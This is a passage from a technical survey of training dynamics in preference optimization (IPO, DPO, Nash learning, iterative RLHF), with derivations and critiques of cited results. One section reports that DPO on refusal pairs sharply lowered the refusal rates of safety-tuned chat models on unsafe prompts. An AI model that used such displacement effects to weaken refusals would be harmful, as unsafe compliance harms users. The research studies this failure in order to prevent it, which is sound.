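where r₀ is its value in the original reference. For α below 1 it settles at r₀ + Bb/(1 − α). Suppose four raters in five prefer the first response, B = 10 and the reference is uniform. With a fixed reference, r settles at 3 nats, the usual IPO equilibrium, and the first response gets 95 per cent of the probability. With α = 0.5 it settles at 6 nats, or 99.75 per cent, and with α = 0.9 at 30 nats. At α = 1 every round adds another 3 nats and r has no equilibrium.

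Chen and colleagues prove a version for any number of responses. It requires that each response do at least as well as the next-ranked one against every rival, and strictly better against some. With α = 1 the policy converges to the top response and its entropy falls to zero. With α and λ both below 1, the published theorem says that the top response eventually has a probability of at least

1 − 1/[exp(Bλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1].

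Here δ is 1 − λ times the smallest gap in average win rate between neighbouring responses, measured against rivals from the fixed source q. The bound also holds only if the reference does not favour the lower-ranked responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that Bλ/(1 − α) controls collapse, so more on-policy sampling, a larger B or a larger α pushes the policy towards one response.

The role of λ in that conclusion is doubtful. The factor λ in the exponent does not follow from the map, because B multiplies the whole preference term and λ only determines the rivals. In the two-response case, λ drops out. Even the published exponent contains λ(1 − λ), because δ includes a factor of 1 − λ, so the exponent is largest at λ = ½ and zero when all the data are on-policy. The map does support the conclusion that B/(1 − α) governs collapse, with λ changing the win-rate gaps in a direction that depends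 on the preferences.

This kind of collapse can happen even when the judge is accurate. The preferences in the model are exact, yet with α = 1 a response that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons still ends up with all the probability. That may be acceptable when only one answer is correct, but when a request has several good answers, the policy loses variety that a large minority of raters preferred.

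### Simulations on HelpSteer

To see how common these patterns are, Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in its scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 matrices with a cycle and 4,924 with a consistent ordering like that of Bradley-Terry preferences, and they left out the rest.

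They then iterated the formula for 3,000 rounds on each matrix. They did not train a language model, so the simulations show how the formula behaves with realistic numbers but don't test whether real training follows it. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillation grew with α and with Bλ but varied widely between matrices. On the ordered matrices, raising either quantity drove the final entropy close to zero. The same regimes appeared when they estimated each preference from only five simulated votes and kept that estimate for the whole run.

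The main simulations held λ at 0.5, so changing Bλ meant changing B. When Chen and colleagues varied B and λ separately on the ordered matrices, a larger B reduced the final entropy, but a larger λ raised it slightly. This result fits the two-response calculation better than the published role of λ.

Cycles were also rare, occurring in 1.6 per cent of the prompts, even though judging different pairs on different attributes makes them more likely. People who weigh attributes differently could create cycles in the same way, but the simulations do not measure how often they do.

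### What carries over to DPO

Chen and colleagues repeat the analysis for DPO, where B is the reciprocal of the usual β. For the rock-paper-scissors cycle the eigenvalues become α ± 4iBλa/√3, so oscillation begins at a quarter of IPO's B. This is because IPO scores a response by its win probability and DPO by its log-odds, which change four times as fast as the probability near one half. With α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, majorities of 54 per cent are enough to destabilise the equilibrium. This instability is counteracted by a DPO round being less likely to reach its optimum, because the margin approaches a distant equilibrium slowly.

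The collapse result also carries over, with 4B in place of B and without the disputed λ. The convergence theorem carries over formally, but its condition contains the square of the smallest probability with which developers sample any response. For three equally likely responses with α = λ = 0.5, the condition requires a β of at least 144. A language model has so many possible responses that the required β would be too large for the theorem to be useful.

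They also show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO's optimum does not depend on which responses developers sample, as long as every response has some chance of being sampled. On-policy sampling then leaves each round's optimum unchanged, and one round can affect the next only if the reference model is updated between them. Under these conditions, if each round is fully trained, training on the model's own outputs does not make DPO collapse.

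In the DPO simulations, oscillation grew with B and λ but, unlike in the IPO simulations, depended little on α. This weak dependence on α may be due to DPO's larger gain, which puts more of the tested settings far beyond the threshold, where the reference has less effect.

### Nash learning as damping

When preferences form a cycle, no single response is best, but there is still a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this policy plays each move with equal probability. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains towards such an equilibrium, usually with a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. Training can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Averaging all past policies would remove the circling but require storing and running every past model, so researchers look for methods whose latest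 policy converges.

In the simplest method, self-play, the policy takes a small step towards responses that beat its current self. With a learning rate η and a KL coefficient β, the step is

log πₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ) log πₜ + ηβ log π₀ + ηPπₜ.

This is Chen and colleagues' map with α = 1 − ηβ, B = η and λ = 1. For the three-response cycle, the equilibrium is stable when the step size η < 2β/(β² + a²/3). The KL penalty supplies the damping, so at a = 0.4, weakening it from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 lowers the limit on η from 3.2 to 0.37.

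*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds damping by looking ahead. The method takes a trial step, checks which responses beat the resulting policy, and uses that information to update the original policy. The effect resembles that of a PID controller's derivative term.

In the example, EGPO's look-ahead step damps deviations even without a KL penalty. Let ω = ηa/√3. Plain self-play multiplies a deviation by 1 + iω, whose magnitude is always above one. The look-ahead step multiplies it by 1 − ω² + iω, whose magnitude is below one for any ω between 0 and 1. With η = 1 and a = 0.4, the deviation grows by 2.6 per cent per step under plain self-play and shrinks by 2.6 per cent per step under EGPO.

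Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, each step of their method, EGPO, multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the policy by at most 1 − ηβ. Random errors in the updates add a constant error but do not slow the convergence. The original Nash method, Nash-MD, is guaranteed the same factor, but at a fixed learning rate it leaves an error proportional to η/β. EGPO's theorem requires the learning rate η to be at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), where K is the number of responses. For three responses and β = 0.1, η can be 0.14, and the error bound halves in about 49 steps. For a language model, K is so large that the highest learning rate the theorem allows is practically zero.

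In their language-model experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained gemma-2-2b on safety prompts for ten epochs, with a second fine-tuned gemma model as the judge. For each method, the table gives the best checkpoint's win rate against the reference policy, then EGPO's range of win rates against that method's two best checkpoints.

| Method | Win rate against the reference (%) | EGPO's win rate against the method (%) |
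|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4 | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9 | 53–56 |
| Plain self-play (online IPO) | 72.8 | 56–58 |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 71.9 | 51–53 |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.2 | 74 |

EGPO came first in every comparison, but the same judge supplied the training signal, selected the checkpoints and scored the results. The table also doesn't show that damping caused EGPO's lead. Plain self-play did much better than the reference, and the two versions of Nash-MD differed by far more than EGPO and Nash-MD did, so implementation details clearly mattered.

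Zhou and colleagues call the judge's preferences non-transitive because magnetic preference optimization beat Nash-MD head to head despite a lower win rate against the reference. Both methods beat the reference, however, so the three policies have a consistent order and do not form a cycle. The win rates conflict with a single Bradley-Terry score per policy, but they are not evidence of the rotation that EGPO is meant to damp.

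In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) object that EGPO requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical for text. Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by sampling from the ten most likely tokens at a high temperature.

Tiapkin and colleagues study self-play for policies with shared parameters, where the usual convexity arguments fail. They show that its gradient equals that of online IPO up to scaling and clipping, and that the latest policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how far a parameter change can move the policy. Their proof needs this condition because the policy is its own opponent, so each update also changes the best reply. For the same reason, their guarantee for noisy gradients uses batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps.

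Their remedy uses the previous outer policy as a second anchor. Each outer step solves the game with an extra penalty for moving away from that policy. In effect, the policy responds to its next version instead of its current one. In the three-response example without a KL penalty to the reference, each outer step multiplies a deviation by 1/(1 − iω), whose magnitude is below one for every step size. The method converges without the earlier condition on the KL penalty. Solving each outer step exactly would take a lot of computation, so the practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the policy as the second anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues describe its results on synthetic games and language models as competitive.

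### When the reward model learns from the policy

Iterative RLHF adds another feedback route by placing a reward model between the raters and the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. They use "collapse" to mean a loss of quality. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on data concentrated around those responses fails to correct the errors and can reinforce them.

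Their explanation starts from the derivative of the policy's objective. A change in the policy affects its expected reward directly, but it also changes the data and therefore the next reward model. Standard training follows only the direct effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that including the indirect effect amounts to training on an adjusted reward,

r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

The vector I(x, y) describes how giving response y more weight in the data would move the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average reward fastest. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy leads to exactly one reward model.

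Computing I exactly is too expensive for a large model, so their repair, foresighted policy optimization, uses an approximation. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction is proportional to

−(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where U is the true value of the response and ∇r the gradient of its reward with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction penalises overrated responses, especially those whose scores would change most with training. Since U is unknown in practice, a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's own predictions changed between its last two updates.

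In a ten-dimensional simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training approached the true optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true values. This mechanism therefore differs from the one in Chen and colleagues' map, where collapse happens even when preferences are known perfectly.

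For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round the policy generated eight responses and was trained on the highest-scoring one. They updated only the final layer of the reward model, which fits the convexity assumption better than full retraining would. They then used a separate model to compare the corrected and standard policies on 817 TruthfulQA questions. When the correction used the simulated rater's true preferences, the corrected policy was rated better in 63.2 per cent of untied comparisons. Without this information, the figure was 54.6 per cent, with 374 ties.

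The second result is the fairer test, because the first version had access to the rater's preferences while choosing among responses and standard training did not. It is also much weaker. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided and reflects variation between questions, not between training runs. These comparisons show which final policy the judge preferred, but do not establish that the standard policy had collapsed.

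### A loop that contracts towards certainty

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own responses, with no outside labels after the start. Fu and colleagues use the model's own log-probability, log πₜ(y|x), as the reward and the current policy as the reference. They prove that the process can overcome a poor starting model and describe it as a contraction that guards against collapse.

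The contracting quantity is the average of 1/πₜ(y\*|x), where y\* is the policy's own most likely response. It is large when the policy is uncertain and reaches its minimum of one when the policy is certain. For any chosen δ, the theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top response a probability of at most 1 − δ. With n samples per round, this bound falls like 1/√n. The theorem does not establish that the top response is correct or that people would prefer it.

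The exact update makes the direction plain. Solving one round gives

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ^(1 + 1/β),

which multiplies every log-ratio by 1 + 1/β. If a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the right one with 0.3, then at β = 1 the gap of 0.29 nats doubles each round and exceeds 9 nats after five. The theorem uses a much smaller β, of order 1/√n or less. At n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, a single round widens the gap to 29 nats. By Chen and colleagues' measure this is entropy collapse. An even split between two answers is an unstable equilibrium of this loop, and the loop contracts only in the sense that it approaches certainty.

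The claim about poor starting models is also weaker than it appears. The theorem assumes a positive lower limit c on the probability of the policy's top response, for every prompt and every round, including the start. Its bound is proportional to

1/√c + √k₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2),

where k₀ is the starting average of 1/π₀(y\*|x) and T the number of rounds. The second term, which fades as training continues, represents the influence of the starting model. But the assumption already forces k₀ to be at most 1/c, so this term can never exceed the first, and more rounds can improve the bound by a factor of two at most. The theorem also assumes that the top response stays ahead of its closest rival by a fixed ratio throughout training, which excludes the near-ties where sharpening is most arbitrary.

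Sharpening can still be useful, because concentrating probability on a model's most likely answer will raise accuracy if that answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The benefit comes from the starting model's ranking of answers, which the exact update preserves.

These results differ most in where they assume the judgement comes from. Chen and colleagues hold it fixed outside the loop, so repeated training on ordered preferences concentrates the policy on the raters' favourite response, even if the starting model ranked it last. Gauthier and colleagues also place the raters outside the loop, but the raters' judgement reaches the policy through a reward model that may be unable to represent it. Fu and colleagues put the judge inside the loop, where no later evidence can correct it. The results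 also use different standards of success: a policy with a stable mixture of responses, one with high true utility, or one that is certain of its own answer. A self-rewarding model that becomes certain of a wrong answer meets the third standard but fails the second.

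## The view that a stable margin can hide a failing model

On this view, a proof that the preference margin is stable concerns the wrong quantity, because the margin can grow steadily, or settle where theory predicts, while the model becomes less and less likely to give the preferred response. The margin equation of Xu and colleagues cannot represent this failure because it assumes only two possible responses, so whatever probability one loses the other gains. A real model has many other responses, which can gain probability while both of these lose it.

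### Two log-probabilities instead of one margin

Let ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ be the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. A step on the DPO loss for one pair moves the parameters along s⁺ − s⁻ with a weight of w = βσ(−z). In continuous time this gives

dℓ⁺/dt = w(‖s⁺‖² − s⁺·s⁻),

dℓ⁻/dt = w(s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁻‖²).

The squared norms are the direct effects of the two pushes. The inner product s⁺·s⁻ is the side effect: it measures how much a parameter change that raises one response also raises the other. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

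dΔ/dt = w‖s⁺ − s⁻‖²,

which is never negative.

Suppose the squared norms are 1 and 2, the inner product is 1.2 and w is 1. The log-probability of the preferred response changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and that of the rejected response at 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Both fall, but the margin rises at a rate of 0.6.

IPO obeys the same equations with a different w, which reaches zero at the target margin. If the gradients stayed constant, an IPO run with τ = 0.1 would raise the margin from 0 to 5 nats and stop. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the preferred response would fall by 1.7 nats, an 81 per cent loss of probability. IPO's Lyapunov function, the squared distance to the target, would decrease throughout, but it does not measure where the probability goes.

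In two dimensions, IPO's equilibrium is a line containing every combination of ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ with the right difference. Near the line, one eigenvalue of the system is negative and the other is zero. Training therefore corrects any disturbance that changes the margin, but not one that lowers both log-probabilities equally, such as an update from another pair.

A controller on β cannot fix this, because the system has two outputs but only one input. β enters only through w, which multiplies both equations, so under gradient flow on a single pair, every value of β moves the parameters along the same path, only at a different speed. IPO also follows that path but stops at its target.

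*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and shows that it causes trouble when the inner product is large relative to the gradient norms. With equal weights on the two responses, there are three cases:

| Inner product s⁺·s⁻ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Above ‖s⁺‖² | Falls | Falls |
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
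| Above ‖s⁻‖² | Rises | Rises |

The inner product cannot exceed both squared norms, so the margin grows in every case. The last row is a safety concern when the rejected response is harmful, because training then makes that response more likely.

### Where the probability goes

Several groups had seen preferred responses become less likely during DPO before Razin and colleagues gave the first full account of this effect, called likelihood displacement. Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the supervised training that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers and still saw the effect, so it needs neither many examples nor long responses. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in all these runs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of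 "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, and the tokens that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". They found similar results with IPO, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement.

They explain this by how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. This also raises the score of any third token whose vector points in that direction.

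For example, suppose the token vectors had a single coordinate measuring how strongly each token expresses denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 2 = −1. The score of "Yes" rises by 1, and the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they would end at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1 nat, but "Yes" is more than four times as likely as before. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which partly offsets this effect.

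In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain this, because no part of the training data rewarded helpfulness.

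To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from their theory. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of each response, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

This score has the form of the equation for ℓ⁺ with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in ℓ⁺. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs chosen at five levels of the score. On the UltraFeedback dataset, sets with higher scores did more damage for every model tested, and the sets with the lowest scores made preferred responses more likely. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict the damage.

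In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have the highest scores. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop, and it raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses did. However, this method discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

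*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why long DPO runs make even desired outputs less likely. The effect shifts probability onto whichever output is already most likely under the model. This follows from the softmax. A gradient step on the scores that lowers one response's log-probability raises each other response's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.099 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 1 raises the other three scores by 0.80, 0.10 and 0.099. The most likely response rises to 0.89, and the second falls from 0.10 to 0.055. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second and third responses, because the rejected one had a probability of only 0.001.

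DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If every response had its own independent score, this push would exactly cancel the side effects, and the preferred response could only become more likely. The cancellation fails when responses share features, as "No" and "Never" do. It also fails for longer responses, because after the first word that differs, the two pushes act on predictions in different contexts.

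*Gradient-Gated DPO* measures squeezing in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. *SPS* (2026) describes the same mechanism in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of unlikely tokens concentrates the distribution on dominant ones and makes outputs less diverse.

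Training can make a model's most likely answer more probable even when the preferred responses also gain probability. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers from its own samples. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. Monitoring only the labelled pairs would not have revealed this.

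### Two weights for two responses

The natural remedy is a second input. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the system for any preference loss by giving the responses separate weights, d⁺ and d⁻, which they call incentives:

dℓ⁺/dt = d⁺‖s⁺‖² − d⁻ s⁺·s⁻,

dℓ⁻/dt = d⁺ s⁺·s⁻ − d⁻‖s⁻‖².

When the inner product is positive, which is typical in fine-tuning, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise exactly when

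s⁺·s⁻/‖s⁺‖² ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ ‖s⁻‖²/(s⁺·s⁻).

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the example above, it runs from 1.2 to 1.67. DPO and IPO always have a ratio of 1, which is below the band, so both responses become less likely. With a ratio of 2, both would become more likely. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike and closes when they point in the same direction.

The band also explains a side effect of adding a supervised loss on the preferred response. Such a loss adds a constant λ to d⁺, making the ratio 1 + λ/w. In the example, the ratio is inside the band while w is between 1.5λ and 5λ. At the start of training, w may be too large, which puts the ratio below the band. As the margin grows, w shrinks until the ratio passes the upper limit and the probability of the rejected response begins to rise too. Chen, Wu and colleagues saw a similar drift with CPO, which includes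 such a term. Its gradients allowed a wide band, but its ratio was often at or above the upper limit.

Their own method, reward calibration, rescales the two weights so that their ratio equals ‖s⁻‖/‖s⁺‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the ratio becomes 1.41. The preferred response then rises at 0.18, the rejected one falls at 0.25, and the margin grows at 0.43 instead of 0.6. The middle depends only on the norms, so the method does not need to measure the inner product. It smooths the ratios with a running average because stochastic gradients are noisy.

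In tests on models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, calibrated runs more often preserved the preferred response while suppressing the rejected one. The effect on benchmarks depended on how badly the original run had gone. Calibration raised DPO's average over six tests from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B gain calls for caution because the uncalibrated DPO model's scores are identical to those of a second failed model on three of the tests, and near chance on two of those three, yet it solves as many GSM8K arithmetic problems as the healthy models. An evaluation error could explain that pattern as well as displacement could.

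Two other methods change the ratio without measuring gradients. They assume that pushing a rejected response down does most harm once it is already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a gate,

g = σ(50(p − 0.10)),

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The gate is close to 1 for a probable response and can fall to 0.007 for a very improbable one. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities with a threshold of 0.005, and its gate never falls below 0.44. Training treats g as a constant in each step, so the ratio of the weights is 1/g.

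In the example, the gate has to be between 0.6 and 0.83 to keep the ratio inside the band. Below 0.6, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses rise, which opens the gate again. With constant gradients, the rejected response's average token probability would therefore settle at 0.108, where g = 0.6, while the preferred response's probability kept rising. DPO without a gate has no such equilibrium.

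The next table gives results for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, measured as changes in nats from the model before preference training. DPO-Shift scales the rejected term by one coefficient shared by all pairs, and Cal-DPO pulls the scaled log-ratios towards fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
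| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean token probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, low-probability tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO end with the same margin to two decimal places. Yet one has lowered the log-probability of preferred responses and the other has raised it, and IPO has lowered the log-probability of unrelated responses by more than five times as much. This is the most direct evidence that the margin does not describe the state of a model.

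The size of the problem depends on the model and the data. Across four models and two datasets, DPO's effect on preferred responses ranged from −11.90 to +1.13 nats, and on Anthropic-HH it was nearly zero for LLaMA-7B. Gating made the change positive in all eight settings. It is less clear whether that produces better answers, because the comparison used only 30 prompts.

CW-DPO, a method for models that process images and text, uses almost the same device. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues multiply the rejected term by a "cooling weight" that shrinks as the response's average log-probability per token falls. They first prepare the model with supervised training that includes mildly wrong captions. In tests on image captions, DPO changed the model's output distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.45 and CW-DPO by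 about 0.15. DPO often put more than 80 per cent of the probability on the top token, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for CW-DPO. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO and stayed at 0.08 to 0.10 under CW-DPO.

With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, CW-DPO scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for DPO. The cooling weight seems to be a minor cause of this gain. Replacing it with a constant lowered the score by 1.1 points, whereas dropping the first stage lowered it by 5.0. The first stage may also work for a different reason than the one Zhang and colleagues give. Its formula requires the average negative log-likelihood of the wrong captions to stay above a threshold, which limits how probable they can be, but Zhang and colleagues describe this constraint as keeping some probability on those captions.

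Jian and colleagues combine DPO with supervised training in a two-level problem. The main weights learn to reproduce good responses, and small added matrices learn the preferences. A further term penalises pairs for which ‖s⁻‖ exceeds ‖s⁺‖. Since the inner product is at most ‖s⁺‖‖s⁻‖, removing that excess ensures that the preferred response's probability does not fall. Jian and colleagues present the term as a safeguard against a rise in the rejected response's probability, but their own bound implies that preventing such a rise would require a penalty with the opposite sign.

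Their results on GSM8K show how much DPO can damage a small model, and how much the method recovers:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| Supervised training | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Supervised training, then the two-level method | 49.3 | 54.4 |

The comparison does not separate the effect of the two-level structure from that of the extra supervised loss that comes with it. Jian and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that the signed change in the preferred response's probability is always at least as large as the change in the rejected response's. This is true of log-probabilities but false of probabilities. In the example above, if the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.01, the first falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the second at 0.01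 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the gap between the probabilities shrinks while the margin grows.

Another remedy is to link the probabilities of the two responses so that the margin determines both. Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *C2-DPO* that the DPO loss can be derived from a problem that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset, and that this problem's optimal policy tends to make both responses less likely. They add a constraint on the pair's probability mass. An earlier version of the paper (2025) proves that if the constraint uses a monotonic function, the preferred response ends above its reference probability and the rejected one below.

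The reason is clearest when the pair's total probability stays fixed. In the earlier example, the two probabilities fell from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.01. If they had to keep adding up to 0.5, the same growth in the margin would take them to about 0.45 and 0.05. The margin is then enough to determine both probabilities again, though the constraint does not control how the other half of the probability is distributed. Asadi and colleagues report improvements over DPO on several models.

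### How many variables a sufficient state needs

Defenders of stability analysis can accept all of this. Two log-probabilities with a rule for how they change are still a dynamical system, and the disentanglement band is a stability-style result because it gives the range of a design parameter in which the system behaves as intended. The problem is the choice of state, not the method. Xu and colleagues concede that the margin is a poor guide to performance, reporting a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark. Two of them, Xu and Bouyarmane, also co-wrote C2-DPO.

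Squeezing also has a more direct link to the feedback calculations used for optimizers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow rapidly along directions of high curvature when training lowers a response's probability. In the quadratic example, a step up the loss multiplies the error by 1 + ηh instead of 1 − ηh. This factor is always greater than 1 and is largest where the curvature h is largest. As a remedy, the paper proposes an optimizer that avoids sharply curved regions.

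The reply is right, but it gives up much of what made the margin equation attractive. That equation was closed: the margin alone determined how fast the margin would change. The two-variable system also needs two norms and an inner product, which change as the model trains. If there are N pairs, the preferred response of pair j obeys

dℓⱼ⁺/dt = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ sⱼ⁺·(sᵢ⁺ − sᵢ⁻),

so every pair can affect every other. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* makes the same point about margins, whose exact dynamics depend on how the gradients of different pairs align. For the 36,299 pairs in its HelpSteer3 experiments, a complete description would contain 72,598 log-probabilities and about 2.6 billion inner products.

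If the linear approximation that Sasaki and Sato use for DPO held throughout training, the inner products would be constants and the log-probabilities would form a closed system. Otherwise, the next step can be determined only from the full set of parameters and the optimizer's memory. Xu and colleagues try to represent the influence of other pairs with one fitted coefficient by assuming that the inner products between pairs are roughly independent with a mean of zero. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, especially for LoRA, where all gradients lie in a small subspace.

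The number of variables needed therefore depends on the question. Two are enough to show whether the preferred response is becoming less likely, but showing whether that is harmful takes at least a third, for the responses that gain probability. In the refusal experiment, the log-probabilities of two refusals could show that both were falling, but not that the model had started to comply. Depending on the task, the third variable could be the probability of the model's most likely answer, as in the multiplication example, or that of a set of harmful answers. Razin and colleagues note that it is hard in general to predict which kinds of response will gain probability.

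### Predicting displacement before training

Estimating the inner product for a single pair takes little compute. CHES needs one pass of the model over the data and no gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues use gradients from the output layer alone, or from the last added matrices in LoRA training. On Mistral-7B, this gave a band with nearly the same width and trend as the full gradient. Calibration lengthened LoRA training of that model from about 11 to 11.4 hours, and full training of Pythia-410M from 50 to 59 minutes.

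The two estimates are closely related. If W is the matrix of token vectors, the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to W is a sum over its tokens. The inner product for two responses is therefore

Σₖ Σₘ αₖₘ (hₖ·hₘ),

where hₖ is the hidden state before token k of one response and hₘ the state before token m of the other. Each coefficient αₖₘ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on the model's predicted probabilities at the two positions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, which Razin and colleagues justify by finding that most of them are positive. One pass of the model also supplies the probabilities needed for the exact coefficients. For two responses of 200 tokens and a model of 8 billion parameters, computing them would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of that pass. Setting them to 1 has a side effect, since nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive,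 so a long rejected response gets a high score because of its length.

One can also account for interactions between pairs without computing billions of inner products. The equation for ℓⱼ⁺ contains only the weighted sum of these products, which is the inner product of sⱼ⁺ with the average update. To measure this sum for every pair at once, one can take a small trial step on a large batch, recompute the log-probabilities and undo the step.

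The harder problem is that all these measurements describe the model at the start of training. Jian and colleagues tracked the quantity ‖s⁺‖² − s⁺·s⁻ while training a small Qwen model with DPO. It started positive and later turned negative, and the probability of the preferred responses rose slightly before it began to fall. A measurement taken before training would have predicted the rise but not the fall. The opposite can also happen. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that some runs fail to preserve the preferred response early in training but preserve it later.

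CHES has a better record because its task is easier. It ranks sets of pairs by how much damage they will do, and the ranking held up over whole training runs, but it does not predict how far the probability of the preferred responses will fall, or when. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) defines an influence score for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh responses in every iteration. The score can identify harmful tokens before each update, so the prediction only has to hold for one step. In DPO the gradients change during training even though the responses are fixed, so a score computed once at the start becomes less reliable the further the policy moves.

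## Whether a moving reference stabilises training

Developers can keep a policy close to its reference by moving the reference, either by copying the current policy into it from time to time or by updating it as a running average of the policy. Both practices can steady training, but they also weaken the pull towards the starting model, which is the usual reason for having a reference.

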